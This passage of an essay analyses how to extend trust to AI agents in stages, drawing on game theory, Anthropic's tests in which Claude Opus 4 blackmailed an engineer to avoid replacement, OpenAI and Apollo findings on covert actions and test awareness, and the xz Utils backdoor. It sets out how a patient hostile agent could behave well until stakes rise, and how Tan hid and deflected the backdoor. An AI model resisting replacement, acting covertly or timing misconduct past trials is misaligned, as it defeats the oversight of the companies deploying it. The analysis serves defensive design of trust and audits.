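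Dismissal can't deter an instance either, since it will end in a few minutes whether it behaves well or badly. A pension wouldn't work, because it is paid later and the instance won't be there to receive it. Shame is harder to rule out, because a person can feel it after retirement even if her misconduct stays secret. Nobody knows whether a model feels anything similar. An agent's apology is weak evidence of remorse, just as its own account of its values is weak evidence of integrity.

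By this argument, an instance is always in its last period, so a company that trusts it as it would trust a bookkeeper is relying on incentives that the instance doesn't have.

### Good conduct without a reward to come

One reply is that training can do for an agent what incentives do for people. During training, a developer scores the model's behavior and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The company then runs the model with those weights fixed. The agent doesn't need to expect a reward for refusing a fraudulent refund, any more than a person raised to be honest needs a bonus for returning a wallet. This reply is strong, but training only favors conduct that looked good to whoever scored it, in situations similar to those the developer used.

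An agent's lack of career incentives also has an advantage. A bookkeeper's record may overstate how well she will behave once she has no career to protect. If an agent truly has no stake in its future, its record doesn't have this problem, because it handled all 3,000 of its clean refunds with no career to protect. Its good conduct may still have depended on something that a promotion would remove, such as instructions that mention a reviewer.

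An employee whose honesty never depended on reward has no reason to behave worse in the last period. In the model by Kreps and colleagues, the cooperative player behaves the same way on the last day as on the first, and the difficulty is telling her apart from an imitator. A bookkeeper retires only once, so her employer can't find out in advance how she will behave in her last week. A company can test an agent for this by telling it in half of the runs that this is its last task before permanent shutdown. If the agent behaves worse in those runs, its good conduct depends on expecting to continue, and the company needs to know that. If its conduct stays the same, that is some evidence of a stable disposition, unless the agent took the announcement for a test.

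The people and companies behind an agent do have a future. A retailer that pays thieves loses money, and a developer whose models cause harm may lose customers or face lawsuits. Fama noted that outside auditors depend largely on their reputation for resisting pressure, and a developer that sells agents for sensitive work is in a similar position. This gives developers a reason to test carefully and correct faults. But this incentive affects the developer in the months before release, whereas a bookkeeper's fear of dismissal affects her at the moment she could take the money. The incentive is also weak if nobody can trace the harm to the developer, if the damage would be far larger than a small vendor could pay, or if the vendor is about to close and so is in its own last period.

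### When a model has a future to protect

A company might try to give its agent career concerns by letting it keep its memory between tasks and training it to value staying in service. Dismissal would then be a real threat, but the agent would also have a reason to hide its mistakes and resist being replaced. Employees have these motives too, but they can look for another job if they expect to be dismissed, while a model facing retirement may have no acceptable alternative.

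In 2025, Anthropic tested how Claude Opus 4 would respond to being replaced by placing it in a fictional company where it could read email (Fortune, 2025). The emails showed that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Anthropic instructed the model to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. According to the system card, which Willison quotes, Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described its replacement as more capable and sharing its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the replacement had different values.

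Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that Opus 4 strongly preferred to argue for its survival by ethical means, and turned to worse ones, including blackmail, when the scenario left no other options. Models from several other developers also misbehaved in Anthropic's wider tests that year. The tests show that threatening a model with replacement can lead to serious misconduct, but not how often this would happen in ordinary work, where an agent would rarely come across evidence of an engineer's affair.

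They also don't establish that Opus 4 wanted to survive. If it had cared only about achieving its goals, it should have welcomed a more capable successor with the same values. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from Anthropic, suggests that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. Science fiction supplied many examples. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. Even if the explanation is right, a threat that a model sends while imitating a villain can do the engineer the same harm.

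Kutasov and colleagues also tried to train the behavior away. Across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of a model refusing similar temptations lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the model's ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations worked equally well, even though in them the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice.

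That is good evidence that training can replace incentives, since nobody paid Sonnet 4 to behave better or threatened it with dismissal. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96 percent of runs in one version of the test, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never do.

A perfect score on that test is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic had trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 directly on similar scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations unlike its training. The test is also now famous, so newer models' training data may include descriptions of it. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by using models whose initial training came before Anthropic published the scenario. Anthropic says its audits can't yet rule out that a Claude model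 would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

Anthropic has also tried to make retirement less threatening. In November 2025, it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model about its preferences when it retires, but did not promise to act on them. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the first model to go through the full process, which retired in January 2026. Paid users can still talk to it, and Anthropic gave it a newsletter because it expressed an interest in sharing its thoughts. The company has not committed to doing the same for every model, because the cost of keeping models available rises with each one.

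Becker and Stigler proposed a pension that an employee loses if she misbehaves. Anthropic's commitments resemble a pension, but Anthropic keeps a model's weights however the model behaved, so the promise can't deter misconduct. It can only reduce what a model might think it has to lose. If preservation depended on a clean record, a model that valued preservation would have a reason to conceal its failures. The unconditional promise is therefore safer, provided that models have such preferences and believe it. Neither announcement reports a test of whether knowing about the promise makes a model less likely to resist replacement.

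A company that plans to switch off its refund agent can take the simpler precaution of not giving it access to emails about the decision or to information about the private affairs of the person making it. The agent doesn't need either to handle refunds.

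## Starting small: when rising stakes expose bad intent and when they reward patience

A company can't threaten an AI agent with a lost pension, but it can limit how much the agent could gain by misbehaving. If the agent starts with $50 refunds, it can steal only $50 at a time, and if it does, the company learns not to trust it after a small loss. This is the best theoretical case for graduated authority. The approach works well against an impatient agent, but a patient one can wait to steal until its limit is higher.

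### How small stakes sort partners

*Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) models a long partnership in which neither side knows the other's motives. The partners jointly set the stakes, and each decides over time whether to cooperate or betray. Good partners can keep cooperating with each other indefinitely, while bad ones will eventually betray. Watson's later paper, *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002), finds that good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are about each other at first. They generally start small and raise the stakes over time.

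Suppose a manager thinks nine out of ten agents would steal. An honest agent would be worth $10,000 to her, and a thief with full authority would cost her $20,000. If she grants full authority at once, she can expect to lose $17,000. If she first offers a trial in which a thief can take only $100, and every thief takes it, she can expect to gain about $910. The trial makes it worthwhile to look for the one honest agent in ten.

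The weak point is the assumption that every thief takes the $100. Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) had already examined someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. Only conduct can show reliability, so that person benefits from building a reputation through accurate information or useful work, and can later benefit from exploiting it. Hua and Watson's *Starting small in project choice* (2022) describes one of Sobel's examples, in which a lender chooses the size of each loan and the borrower, who may be a friend or an enemy, either invests the money or defaults. The loans gradually get larger, which gives an enemy a reason to act like a friend for a while. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to manage a source of secret intelligence, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in models of this kind.

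### When a hostile agent waits

Suppose a hostile agent could gain x_t by betraying the company at stage t, after which it would lose all its authority. Let δ be the value to the agent now of one dollar gained a stage later. Betraying now brings x_t, and betraying at the next stage is worth δ × x_(t+1) today. The agent therefore waits if:

δ × x_(t+1) > x_t

The agent waits if the stakes rise by a factor of more than 1/δ per stage, which is a rise of more than about 11 percent when δ is 0.9. The table shows three ways to raise a $50 limit, assuming the agent can steal the full limit once.

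| Rise per stage | Limit at stage 10 | Value at stage 1 of stealing at stage 10 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $78 | $30 | Steals at once |
| 11.1% | $129 | $50 | Has no preference |
| 100% | $25,600 | about $9,900 | Waits for the top |

The refund agent in the first section, whose limit went from $50 to $100 to $200, is on the third kind of ladder. A ladder slow enough to expose this agent takes a long time to climb. Going from $50 to $10 million in 5 percent steps takes about 250 promotions, or 21 years at one a month, while doubling the limit each time takes only 18 promotions.

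The agent can also look beyond the next stage, so one large promotion at the end can undo the benefit of a careful start. If the limit rises from $50 to $52.50, then to $55, and then to $5,000, stealing at the last stage is worth about $3,600 to the agent at the start, so it will wait.

If the agent doesn't mind delay, δ is 1, and it waits whenever a later stage offers more. People are impatient partly because they age and have bills to pay, but software has no obvious reason to be impatient. At the other extreme, an instance that cares only about its own few minutes of existence has a δ of zero. It would take the first $50 it could, so small stakes would expose it immediately. The harder case is an agent that cares about what happens after the instance ends, such as what later copies of it can achieve.

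How much a clean record proves therefore depends on how fast the limit rose. If it rose slowly, an impatient thief would already have stolen something, so a clean record is good evidence that the agent isn't that kind of thief. If the limit doubled at every stage, an honest agent and a patient thief would leave the same record, so the record couldn't help tell them apart (the likelihood ratio would be 1). Someone waited in this way to gain trust in the xz Utils software project before planting a backdoor in it.

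Stakes may also vary from task to task instead of rising steadily. In another of Sobel's models, the stakes are random in each period. Suppose each task lets the agent steal a random amount between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely and δ again at 0.9. A thief who can steal only once does best by waiting for a task worth at least about $63, and it will look honest until one arrives.

### The temptation to speed up

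An agent may also benefit from honest work while it waits, as the employee does in Hua and Watson's model of a manager and an employee. In each period, the manager chooses how large a project to assign. If the employee cooperates, both gain in proportion to its size. If he betrays her, the relationship ends, she takes a loss, and he gains x times what he would have gained from honest work on that project. Only he knows x. An employee with a low enough x always gains more from steady work than from betrayal, while one with a higher x will betray her at some point.

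An employee with a given x has no preference between betraying now and in the next period if the size of the project grows by this factor:

next size / current size = (1 − 1/x) / δ

In Hua and Watson's numerical example, δ is about 0.905 and x for the bad employees ranges from 11.5 to 30. The formula gives growth of 0.9 percent per period for an x of 11.5 and 6.8 percent for 30. If projects grow by 5 percent per period, the greediest employees, those with an x above about 20, betray her right away and so reveal themselves, while bad employees with a lower x wait.

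Hua and Watson compare several ways of reaching full-sized projects by period 30. In one, projects start at about 77 percent of full size and grow by 0.9 percent per period, and every bad employee betrays the manager in period one. In another, projects start at only about 15 percent and grow by 6.8 percent, and no bad employee betrays the manager until projects reach full size. Starting smaller doesn't help expose bad employees here, because the faster growth gives them more to wait for.

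The manager may still prefer the second plan. If she would lose less from a betrayal than even the least tempted bad employee would gain, she does better to get 29 periods of honest work and accept the loss at the end. If she would lose more than the most tempted one would gain, she does better to expose all the bad employees at the start. The latter case probably applies to an agent that can wipe a customer database, since the company could lose far more than anyone would gain.

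The plan that exposes everyone early has a serious flaw, because it works only if the manager sticks to it after it seems pointless. After one period of cooperation, she knows that the employee is good, so she has no reason to keep raising the stakes slowly and would rather jump straight to full-sized projects. But a bad employee who expected her to do that would have cooperated in the first period too.

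Watson's two earlier papers differ on whether good and bad partners separate quickly. They do in the 2002 paper, but not in the 1999 paper, which applies a strict test of whether the partners would want to renegotiate. Hua and Watson let the manager revise her plan and find that trust can still develop, with stakes that start small and rise gradually to the maximum.

Companies that use agents will often be tempted to end a trial early. After three months without a bad refund, a sales director may ask why the agent still needs approval for a $60 payment. But if agents can expect successful trials to end early, a patient thief has more reason to behave well during one. A company that wants its trial to expose thieves should therefore set the schedule beforehand and not shorten it because of good results.

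### The risk of losing the chance

Waiting is less attractive if the agent might lose its position first. Suppose there is a chance q at each stage that the company will replace the agent or discover its aims before the next promotion. The agent now waits only if:

δ × (1 − q) × x_(t+1) > x_t

With δ at 0.9 and q at 20 percent, the limit would have to rise by about 39 percent per stage to make waiting worthwhile. Even an agent that doesn't mind delay needs a rise of 11 percent if q is 10 percent. Frequent model updates and surprise audits can therefore encourage a hostile agent to act while the stakes are low. The theft or sabotage would still do some damage, but less than it would later.

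This won't work if the agent expects its replacement to share its aims. If it cares only whether some copy eventually succeeds, losing its own position doesn't matter to it. Anthropic's blackmail tests also showed that the prospect of replacement can provoke misconduct, so a company that relies on this risk should first make sure the agent's early opportunities for harm really are small.

The expected gain from a betrayal also depends on the chance that it succeeds. If a clerk stops nine out of ten thefts, an agent with a $50 limit can expect to gain $5 by trying. Removing the clerk without changing the limit raises the expected gain tenfold. By the waiting condition, that is a much larger promotion than doubling the limit. A company can keep the expected gain level by strengthening its checks as it raises the limit. If it doubles the limit and halves the chance that a theft succeeds, a hostile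 agent gains nothing by waiting.

### Trust-building in the laboratory

These models assume that people calculate carefully. In *Building rational cooperation*, Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) tested how stakes affect cooperation among 110 students at the University of Wisconsin. Each student played 20 rounds of two games, with a new partner each round. In each game, a player could either take some points or give the partner three times as many. Both did better if both gave, but each could earn more by taking. The points a player could take totaled 10 across the two games, and a random draw determined how they were split.

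| Share of the stakes in the second game | Players who cooperated in the first game | Players who cooperated in the second game | Average joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% | 27.5 points |
| 50% | 42% | 14% | 31.2 points |
| 60% | 55% | 16% | 32.7 points |
| 90% | 78% | 8% | 26.0 points |

When the second game was worth more, players cooperated more in the first game and then less in the second. Partners earned most when the second game was worth 1.5 to 2 times as much as the first, which supports starting small in moderation. But even the best average, 32.7 points, was just over half of the 60 they could have earned by cooperating throughout.

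Cooperation in the first game was a poor predictor of cooperation in the second. Both partners cooperated in the first game in 232 of the rounds where both games had something at stake. In the second game, both cooperated again in only 26 of those 232 rounds, and both defected in 127. Some players may have cooperated early to win their partner's trust and then exploit it. Andreoni and Samuelson also found that people cooperated more readily when less was at stake, so some may simply have been generous when they had little to lose.

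Other experiments that Hua and Watson review also support starting small. Players who could choose the stakes in a two-game round used small first stakes to build cooperation, and groups cooperated more when stakes rose gradually.

In *Building trust*, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021) asked whether people would do better without the option of starting small. In their experiment, a sender repeatedly chose whether to trust a receiver, who could then return the trust or default. In the basic version, a sender who refused to trust earned 24 points. A sender who chose low trust earned 32 points if the receiver returned it and 20 if not, and one who chose high trust earned 56 if the receiver returned it and 0 if not. Some senders could choose low, medium or high trust, while others had to choose between high trust and none.

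Many senders who could start small did so and raised their trust after good results, as the theory predicts. But having that option raised joint earnings in only one of the four comparisons, where some receivers were computers programmed always to default and senders gained relatively little from successful trust. Many senders in that comparison refused an all-or-nothing risk but would take a small one. In the other three, most senders were willing to trust fully from the start, and the option of starting small either lowered joint earnings or made no difference.

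Kartal and colleagues argue that gradual trust can be too cautious when most partners are reliable. A lender that gives every new borrower a tiny loan limits its losses but withholds useful money from honest borrowers. Similarly, a company that keeps a reliable refund agent on $50 cases for a year misses out on larger cases the agent could have handled. This caution is probably justified if a bad agent could do irreversible harm, but not if the company can easily recover a mistaken refund.

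The last-period problem affects gradual trust too. Kartal and colleagues point out that a known end date gives the sender less reason to raise the stakes. In a related model with a limited number of trust games, the sender becomes less likely to trust over time, even if the receiver has a perfect record. A company that announces an agent's retirement date might therefore want to lower the agent's limits as that date approaches, at least if the agent knows the date and could have aims of its own.

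### Does a model behave differently when it thinks someone is watching?

A hostile agent can wait for higher stakes only if it can tell a trial from the real thing, or at least a small opportunity from a large one. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, could help it do so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, reported on an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as lying about their work or deliberately doing badly on a test. In artificial tasks that gave the models a reason to act covertly, OpenAI's o3 did so in 13 percent of cases before the training and 0.4 percent after.

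The researchers also found that the models' written reasoning mentioned a possible test 2 percent of the time before training and 20.6 percent after. They then altered the reasoning to see whether this belief affected the models' behavior. The models acted covertly less often when they thought they were being tested than when they thought the situation was real. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that some of the improvement came from the models' awareness of being tested.

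A model can recognize a test without planning to misbehave after it. Drivers slow down when they see a police car, but few of them are planning a serious crime. The tasks were artificial, and a capable model may simply have noticed that. Writing "this may be a test" where the developer can read it would also be a poor way to hide a plan. The 20.6 percent figure counts only suspicions the model wrote down, so it could miss others, and it doesn't measure what the model would do with a larger opportunity.

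The reply is right that the study is not evidence of a long-term plan. But altering the models' reasoning changed what they did, so their awareness of being tested affected their behavior. Good test results therefore overestimate how well the models behave elsewhere.

A model can also wait for higher stakes without carrying a plan from one stage to the next. An instance that remembers nothing about earlier refunds can still read its current limit in its instructions. If training has somehow left the model inclined to steal only when it can take more than $10,000, every instance will behave well at $50. The model would then have the same clean record as the theory's patient thief, who holds back deliberately.

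A company can look for this pattern by giving copies of the agent the same simulated cases with different limits, chosen at random, and comparing their decisions. If the agent approves a doubtful claim only when the limit is high, the company has found a fault it would not have seen in years of $50 refunds. Unchanged decisions are encouraging, but the agent may have recognized the high-limit cases as simulated. The company should therefore base the highest real limit on how much it can afford to lose if the agent has been waiting for a high limit to misbehave.

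## The xz Utils backdoor: trust earned in order to be abused

xz Utils is a free program for compressing files. In February 2024, a trusted volunteer on the project hid a backdoor in it, a secret way into other people's computers. He had done useful work on the program for more than two years before that, much like the enemy in Sobel's model who acts as a friend while the loans are small. Open-source projects do most of their work in public, so outsiders can follow his rise almost message by message.

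### How volunteers rise in an open-source project

Anyone may read open-source code, use it and suggest changes to it. A newcomer usually starts by sending a proposed change, called a *patch*, to a *maintainer*, one of the people in charge of the project. The maintainer reviews the patch and accepts or rejects it. People who send good patches may start reviewing other people's. Some of them later receive *commit rights*, which let them change the official code directly, and a few eventually build and publish the releases that everyone installs.

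These steps resemble the ones at DISA, but projects rarely check a contributor's identity. He can use a false name and never meet anyone, so the maintainer may know almost nothing about him except his record.

A maintainer who reads a patch doesn't have to trust its author very much. But once the volunteer at xz Utils had commit rights, he could add code without anyone's approval, as The Intercept (2024) reported.

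### From a first patch to a compromised release

Nearly 30,000 software packages in Debian and Ubuntu used xz Utils, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). Debian and Ubuntu are *distributions*, ready-to-install collections of Linux software. Yet Lasse Collin had maintained xz Utils alone for years in his own time, and other people's patches often waited, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

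An account called "Jia Tan" sent its first patch, a small settings file for text editors, on October 29, 2021. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), the account then sent further harmless patches, and Collin accepted the first code under Tan's name in February 2022.

In April 2022, someone called "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin had not yet accepted one of Tan's patches, although he had already accepted four others. "Dennis Ens" joined in a month later. Kumar wrote that nothing would improve until the project had a new maintainer. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that xz was "an unpaid hobby project". Ens said he was sorry to hear it and suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. Many of the complainers' email addresses have never turned up elsewhere online, so they were probably false identities created to put pressure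 on Collin.

On June 29, eight months after the first patch, Collin told the mailing list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already". Tan first merged a change alone in December 2022, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024).

Tan took over the releases during 2023. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* dates his first to March, but according to Collin's review notes on Tukaani, the project's website, Tan only signed the tag marking that version in the code. Collin still built the *release archive*, the bundle of files that distributions download. Tan built the archives himself from version 5.4.3 onward.

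He added the hidden code on February 23, 2024, and published it in version 5.6.0 a day later. Version 5.6.1 followed on March 9 with a revised backdoor.

Most of the backdoor was hidden in what looked like test files. A compression program needs odd and damaged files for testing, and nobody can check such files by reading them. The rest, a script that activated the hidden code, was only in the release archives, not in the public code. When certain distributions built xz from an archive, the script put the hidden code into a library that their remote-login program, SSH, loaded. Anyone with the attacker's secret key could then run commands on the server without logging in.

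Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on his Debian systems were using a lot of processor time. A refused login took about 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it, according to his announcement, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024). He traced the delay to xz, warned Debian privately on March 28 and announced the backdoor publicly the next day. By then the two backdoored versions had reached mostly test editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux, in *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), know of no case of anyone using the backdoor.

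### What the record truthfully showed

Tan did genuine work on xz Utils. After the attack, Collin reviewed Tan's commits (recorded changes to the code) and marked most of them "OK". Some had ordinary faults, such as a memory leak. Tan also built the archives for five releases before 5.6.0, and none of them contained anything malicious.

Przymus and Durieux count eight malicious commits, all from 2024, so an audit before that year would have found none. Colomar (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, found 690 commits under Tan's name, though that search covered every branch of the code and may count copies more than once. On these figures, about 1 percent of Tan's commits were malicious, and an auditor who picked 50 of the 690 at random would have had a 55 percent chance of missing all eight.

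A fixed probation period would not have helped much either. Tan could change the code directly for almost 13 months before the first malicious commit, so he would have passed a one-year trial. The five clean releases were weak evidence of reliability, since the formula for clean records puts the upper limit on the failure rate after five trials at 45 percent. Even 500 clean releases would not have ruled out an attack, because Tan needed only one malicious release.

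Much of Tan's record also came after the promotion it might seem to justify. When Collin called Tan practically a co-maintainer, he added that "not much has happened in the git repository yet", meaning the public code. Until then, Tan had mostly helped him privately.

| Decision | Who made it | What it probably relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a patch | Collin | Reading the patch |
| Make Tan a co-maintainer, from mid-2022 | Collin | Eight months of patches, private help, and complaints about delays |
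| Let Tan build the releases, 2023 | Collin | About a year and a half of good work |
| Put 5.6.0 into Debian's test edition, February 2024 | Debian | The reputation of xz Utils |

The second decision was based on need as well as merit, as FHWA's warrants are. Collin did need help, but the false accounts made that need look more urgent than it was, and Tan was the obvious person to meet it.

Debian made the last decision when it added version 5.6.0 two days after its release, presumably because xz had been dependable for well over a decade. Collin had earned most of that reputation, but Tan could use it as soon as he controlled the releases.

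Przymus and Durieux found that Tan changed more lines of documentation and translation than of source code. Such work keeps a contributor visible and attracts little scrutiny, but it is weak evidence that he can safely control what thousands of other programs install.

It would be unfair to call Collin careless. He had no budget or staff, and for more than two years Tan's help was as useful as it seemed. If he had refused everyone he couldn't vet, the patches would have kept waiting.

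### Why an outsider found it

By 2024, Tan both wrote code and built the archives. If someone else had built them from the public code, the script that activated the backdoor would never have reached the distributions. Before the release of 5.4.5, Collin noticed that the files in Tan's archive had the wrong ownership settings, compared the archive with one he had made himself, and found nothing else wrong. A similar comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have exposed the altered script. But Collin had made the earlier one on his own initiative after noticing a problem, and no rule required one for every release.

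A second reader of the code would have been less reliable. In late February 2024, Tan slipped a stray dot into a build file, which stopped xz from turning on one of its security features. The records list Collin as having added the change, so he apparently missed the dot.

Tan was also well placed to deflect warnings. In March 2023, he changed the settings of a Google service that tests open-source software so that its bug reports on xz went to him. When a testing tool began to report errors in xz a year later, he published a fix unrelated to the real cause. He then replaced the backdoor files with versions that didn't trigger the errors, saying the new files would be easier to reproduce. Meanwhile, "Hans Jansen" and other accounts with no history elsewhere urged Debian to adopt 5.6.1.

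Freund could measure the delay on his own machine, so he didn't depend on Tan's explanations. But he was looking into slow logins and had no particular reason to distrust xz, so he might have missed a faster backdoor.

The attacker may have been in a hurry. Developers of systemd, the Linux component through which SSH came to load the xz library, were about to stop loading it automatically, which would have closed the attacker's route. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* reports a security researcher's guess that the planned change sped up the attack. If so, the attacker released the backdoor before it was ready because they risked losing the opportunity, as the waiting condition predicts.

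### How common is this?

The xz case proves that a patient attacker can earn trust in order to abuse it, but it doesn't show how many contributors are like Tan. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes it as apparently the first serious known attack of its kind on widely used open-source software. Ginn and Arasaratnam (2024), in *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert*, describe a similar approach to a popular JavaScript project. The OpenJS Foundation, which hosts the project, received several emails under different names asking it to make their author a maintainer despite little earlier involvement. The foundation refused. It also saw a suspicious pattern in two projects it doesn't host.

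So the public count is one success, one failed attempt and two suspected attempts. Calculating a rate would require knowing how often projects promote people, and nobody seems to publish that number. If, for illustration, widely used projects gave release rights to 10,000 people over ten years, one known betrayal would put the 95 percent upper limit at about five betrayals. If people detect only one betrayal in ten, the limit would rise to about 50, or half a percent, which would still mean that nearly all new maintainers were honest.

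An average like this understates the danger to a project such as xz, because attackers choose their targets. Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably picked xz because it offered a way into SSH and had one developer and a small community. A widely used project with a tired maintainer is much more attractive to attackers than most projects.

When attackers are rare, it is also hard to catch them by looking for strange behavior. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) looks for such behavior in Tan's history. If a program flags 90 percent of attackers and 1 percent of honest contributors, and one new maintainer in 10,000 is an attacker, it will flag about 100 honest people for each attacker it catches. Many would be enthusiastic volunteers who learn fast and put in long hours, as Tan seemed to be. Projects can instead build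 every release archive twice, on computers that different people control. This check doesn't require suspecting anyone, and it works just as well if attackers are more common than expected.

### What changed afterward

GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended both Tan's and Collin's accounts. Collin got his back on April 2. Writing under his username, Larhzu (2024), he explains that he had never given Tan access to the project's older website and code server, so he could move the project back there. Revoking Tan's authority took a day or two, but checking almost three years of commits took much longer, and clean releases came out only on May 29.

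Xz now has a second main maintainer, a long-standing contributor to both xz and a Linux distribution. The developers removed the feature that the backdoor relied on, even though the original patches for it may have been innocent. Przymus and Durieux count 322 people who took part in the project after the discovery, compared with 19 active developers in the months before, though much of that attention probably won't last.

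Some distributions stopped relying on the archives. Arch Linux, for example, began building xz from the public code on the day Freund reported the problem. Other developers cut back on the outside libraries their programs load and wrote new tools for checking packages.

The OpenJS Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation advised projects to have a second developer review changes, including a maintainer's, if possible, and to keep unreadable files to a minimum. They also warned about strangers who endorse one another and requests that create a false sense of urgency. They admitted that none of the usual security practices would stop a persistent manipulator, and they saw proper support for maintainers as the main protection. Collin's emails from 2022 support this view, since a maintainer with a paid colleague would have been harder to rush.

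*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* goes further and proposes collections of software that several parties have reviewed and tested in isolation, so that no project depends on one trusted person. This should work better than a second signature alone, because an attacker who runs several accounts might supply both signatures.

People who buy or install software also want to know who wrote it, according to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026), a report on a meeting about government software security. An identity check would have given Tan something to lose. Two weeks after the discovery, nobody knew who he was, and a government was probably behind the account, according to Fortune (2024). But a government could pass an identity check by supplying a real person with a real passport.

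### What AI agents add

In 2021, an attacker who wanted a record like Tan's had to work for more than two years to build it. AI agents could greatly reduce that work. Tan already seems to have used automatic tools to find typos and translate text, and Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could produce believable contributions for the same purpose. One person could have agents build up a hundred accounts in a hundred projects at the same time, though each account would still need time to age.

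A patient attacker's record looks the same as an honest contributor's until the attack, so having more attackers would weaken even honest records. If cheap agents raise the share of attackers among new maintainers from one in 10,000 to one in 100, a perfect record still leaves a 1 percent chance that its owner is an attacker. To keep people from earning trust with work they didn't do, Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them.

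Some projects now let strangers contribute only after an existing member vouches for them. This can keep out large numbers of unknown agents. It would have done little against Tan after his first few months, because Collin would gladly have vouched for him. Vouching also gives attackers a new reason to cultivate members who vouch too easily.

In all these cases, a person would supply the motive and the patience and use agents to carry out the plan. An agent might also manipulate a maintainer without anyone telling it to. Outsiders can't easily tell the two apart. In February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing charts. After a volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking him. Readers couldn't tell from the post alone how much the agent had done on its own and how much its operator had encouraged.

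The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in August 2026 that an agent in one of its cybersecurity tests had used false identities to press a real maintainer to accept malicious code, which the maintainer rejected. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people.

Unlike Tan, that agent was trying to solve the challenge its testers had set, and the unauthorized activity in the tests lasted a few days. This is evidence that an agent can use deception as a shortcut, but not that agents will do years of honest work to gain a position they can abuse.

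The right response depends on whether a person is directing the agents or an agent has started deceiving people by itself. Banning one account achieves little against a person, who can open another and may switch to a different model. If the agent is acting by itself, its developer can look for the cause and retrain it, and every company that runs the same model needs to know. The maintainer who receives the code usually can't tell which case it is, and has to judge the code without relying on the sender's record.

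## Written rules for promoting and demoting AI agents

A company that promotes agents in steps has to decide what an agent must do to earn each step, who approves it and what reverses it. Some software designers have now written such rules. Hospitals have more experience with the problem, because they have to let trainee doctors treat patients before anyone can be sure the trainees are ready.

### Entrusting doctors with one task at a time

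In 2005, the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate proposed organizing training around *entrustable professional activities*, tasks that a supervisor can hand over to a trainee who is ready for them. Supervisors decide about each task separately. A trainee might handle routine births alone but still have a senior doctor beside her when delivering twins.

Ten Cate and his colleagues later described five levels of supervision. At the lowest, the trainee only watches. She then does the task with a supervisor in the room, then with one who can come quickly, and then without supervision. At the highest level, she supervises others.

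Supervisors use this scale to rate how much help a trainee needs instead of how good she is. That seems easier to judge. In a 2014 study of anesthesia training, Weller and colleagues found that assessments were more reliable when supervisors rated how independently a trainee could manage the case.

A trainee's rating still depends heavily on who gives it. Kelleher and colleagues (2020) analyzed several years of entrustment ratings of internal medicine trainees in Cincinnati and found that differences between supervisors explained more of the variation than differences between trainees did. Reliability was only fair even after three years of ratings. Hospitals therefore often leave lasting decisions to a committee that has seen ratings from many supervisors.

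Medical supervisors also look for qualities other than skill. Ten Cate and Chen (2020) list integrity, reliability, initiative and humility, by which they mean knowing one's limits and asking for help. The rules for AI agents copy medicine's separate tasks and levels more closely than they copy this list.

### Five scores and twenty sessions

Sato's Progressive Trust draft has the most detailed rules. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Sato submitted it as an individual, and it is not a standard. The September 2026 version expires in March 2027.

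The draft gives each agent five scores between 0 and 1, based on signed records that the agent can't edit.

| Score | Weight in the overall score | What raises it | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 30% | Confidence in actions that the rules permit | Confidence in actions that the rules forbid |
| Judgment | 25% | Asking for help with a decision that needed a person | Asking about trivial matters, or not asking when unsure |
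| Effectiveness | 20% | Reaching the declared goal | Breaking policy or losing permission to continue |
| Precision | 15% | Rarely having to undo its own actions | Often having to undo them |
| Adaptability | 10% | Changing its approach after a refusal and succeeding | Repeating the refused request |

The software recommends a promotion if all five scores meet the company's thresholds, each score is based on at least 20 sessions, no score is declining, and the agent has had no "strongly negative" event in the past 30 days. A person then has to approve the promotion, and the company can't switch this requirement off.

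Some of these conditions conflict. Under the draft, an agent that declares 90 percent confidence and gets permission 90 percent of the time has perfect self-assessment. But the draft also normally counts a strongly negative event each time the rule-checking software refuses an action the agent was that confident about. If the agent attempts 50 such actions in a month, it has about a 0.5 percent chance of avoiding a refusal. An agent with perfect self-assessment would therefore almost never qualify for promotion.

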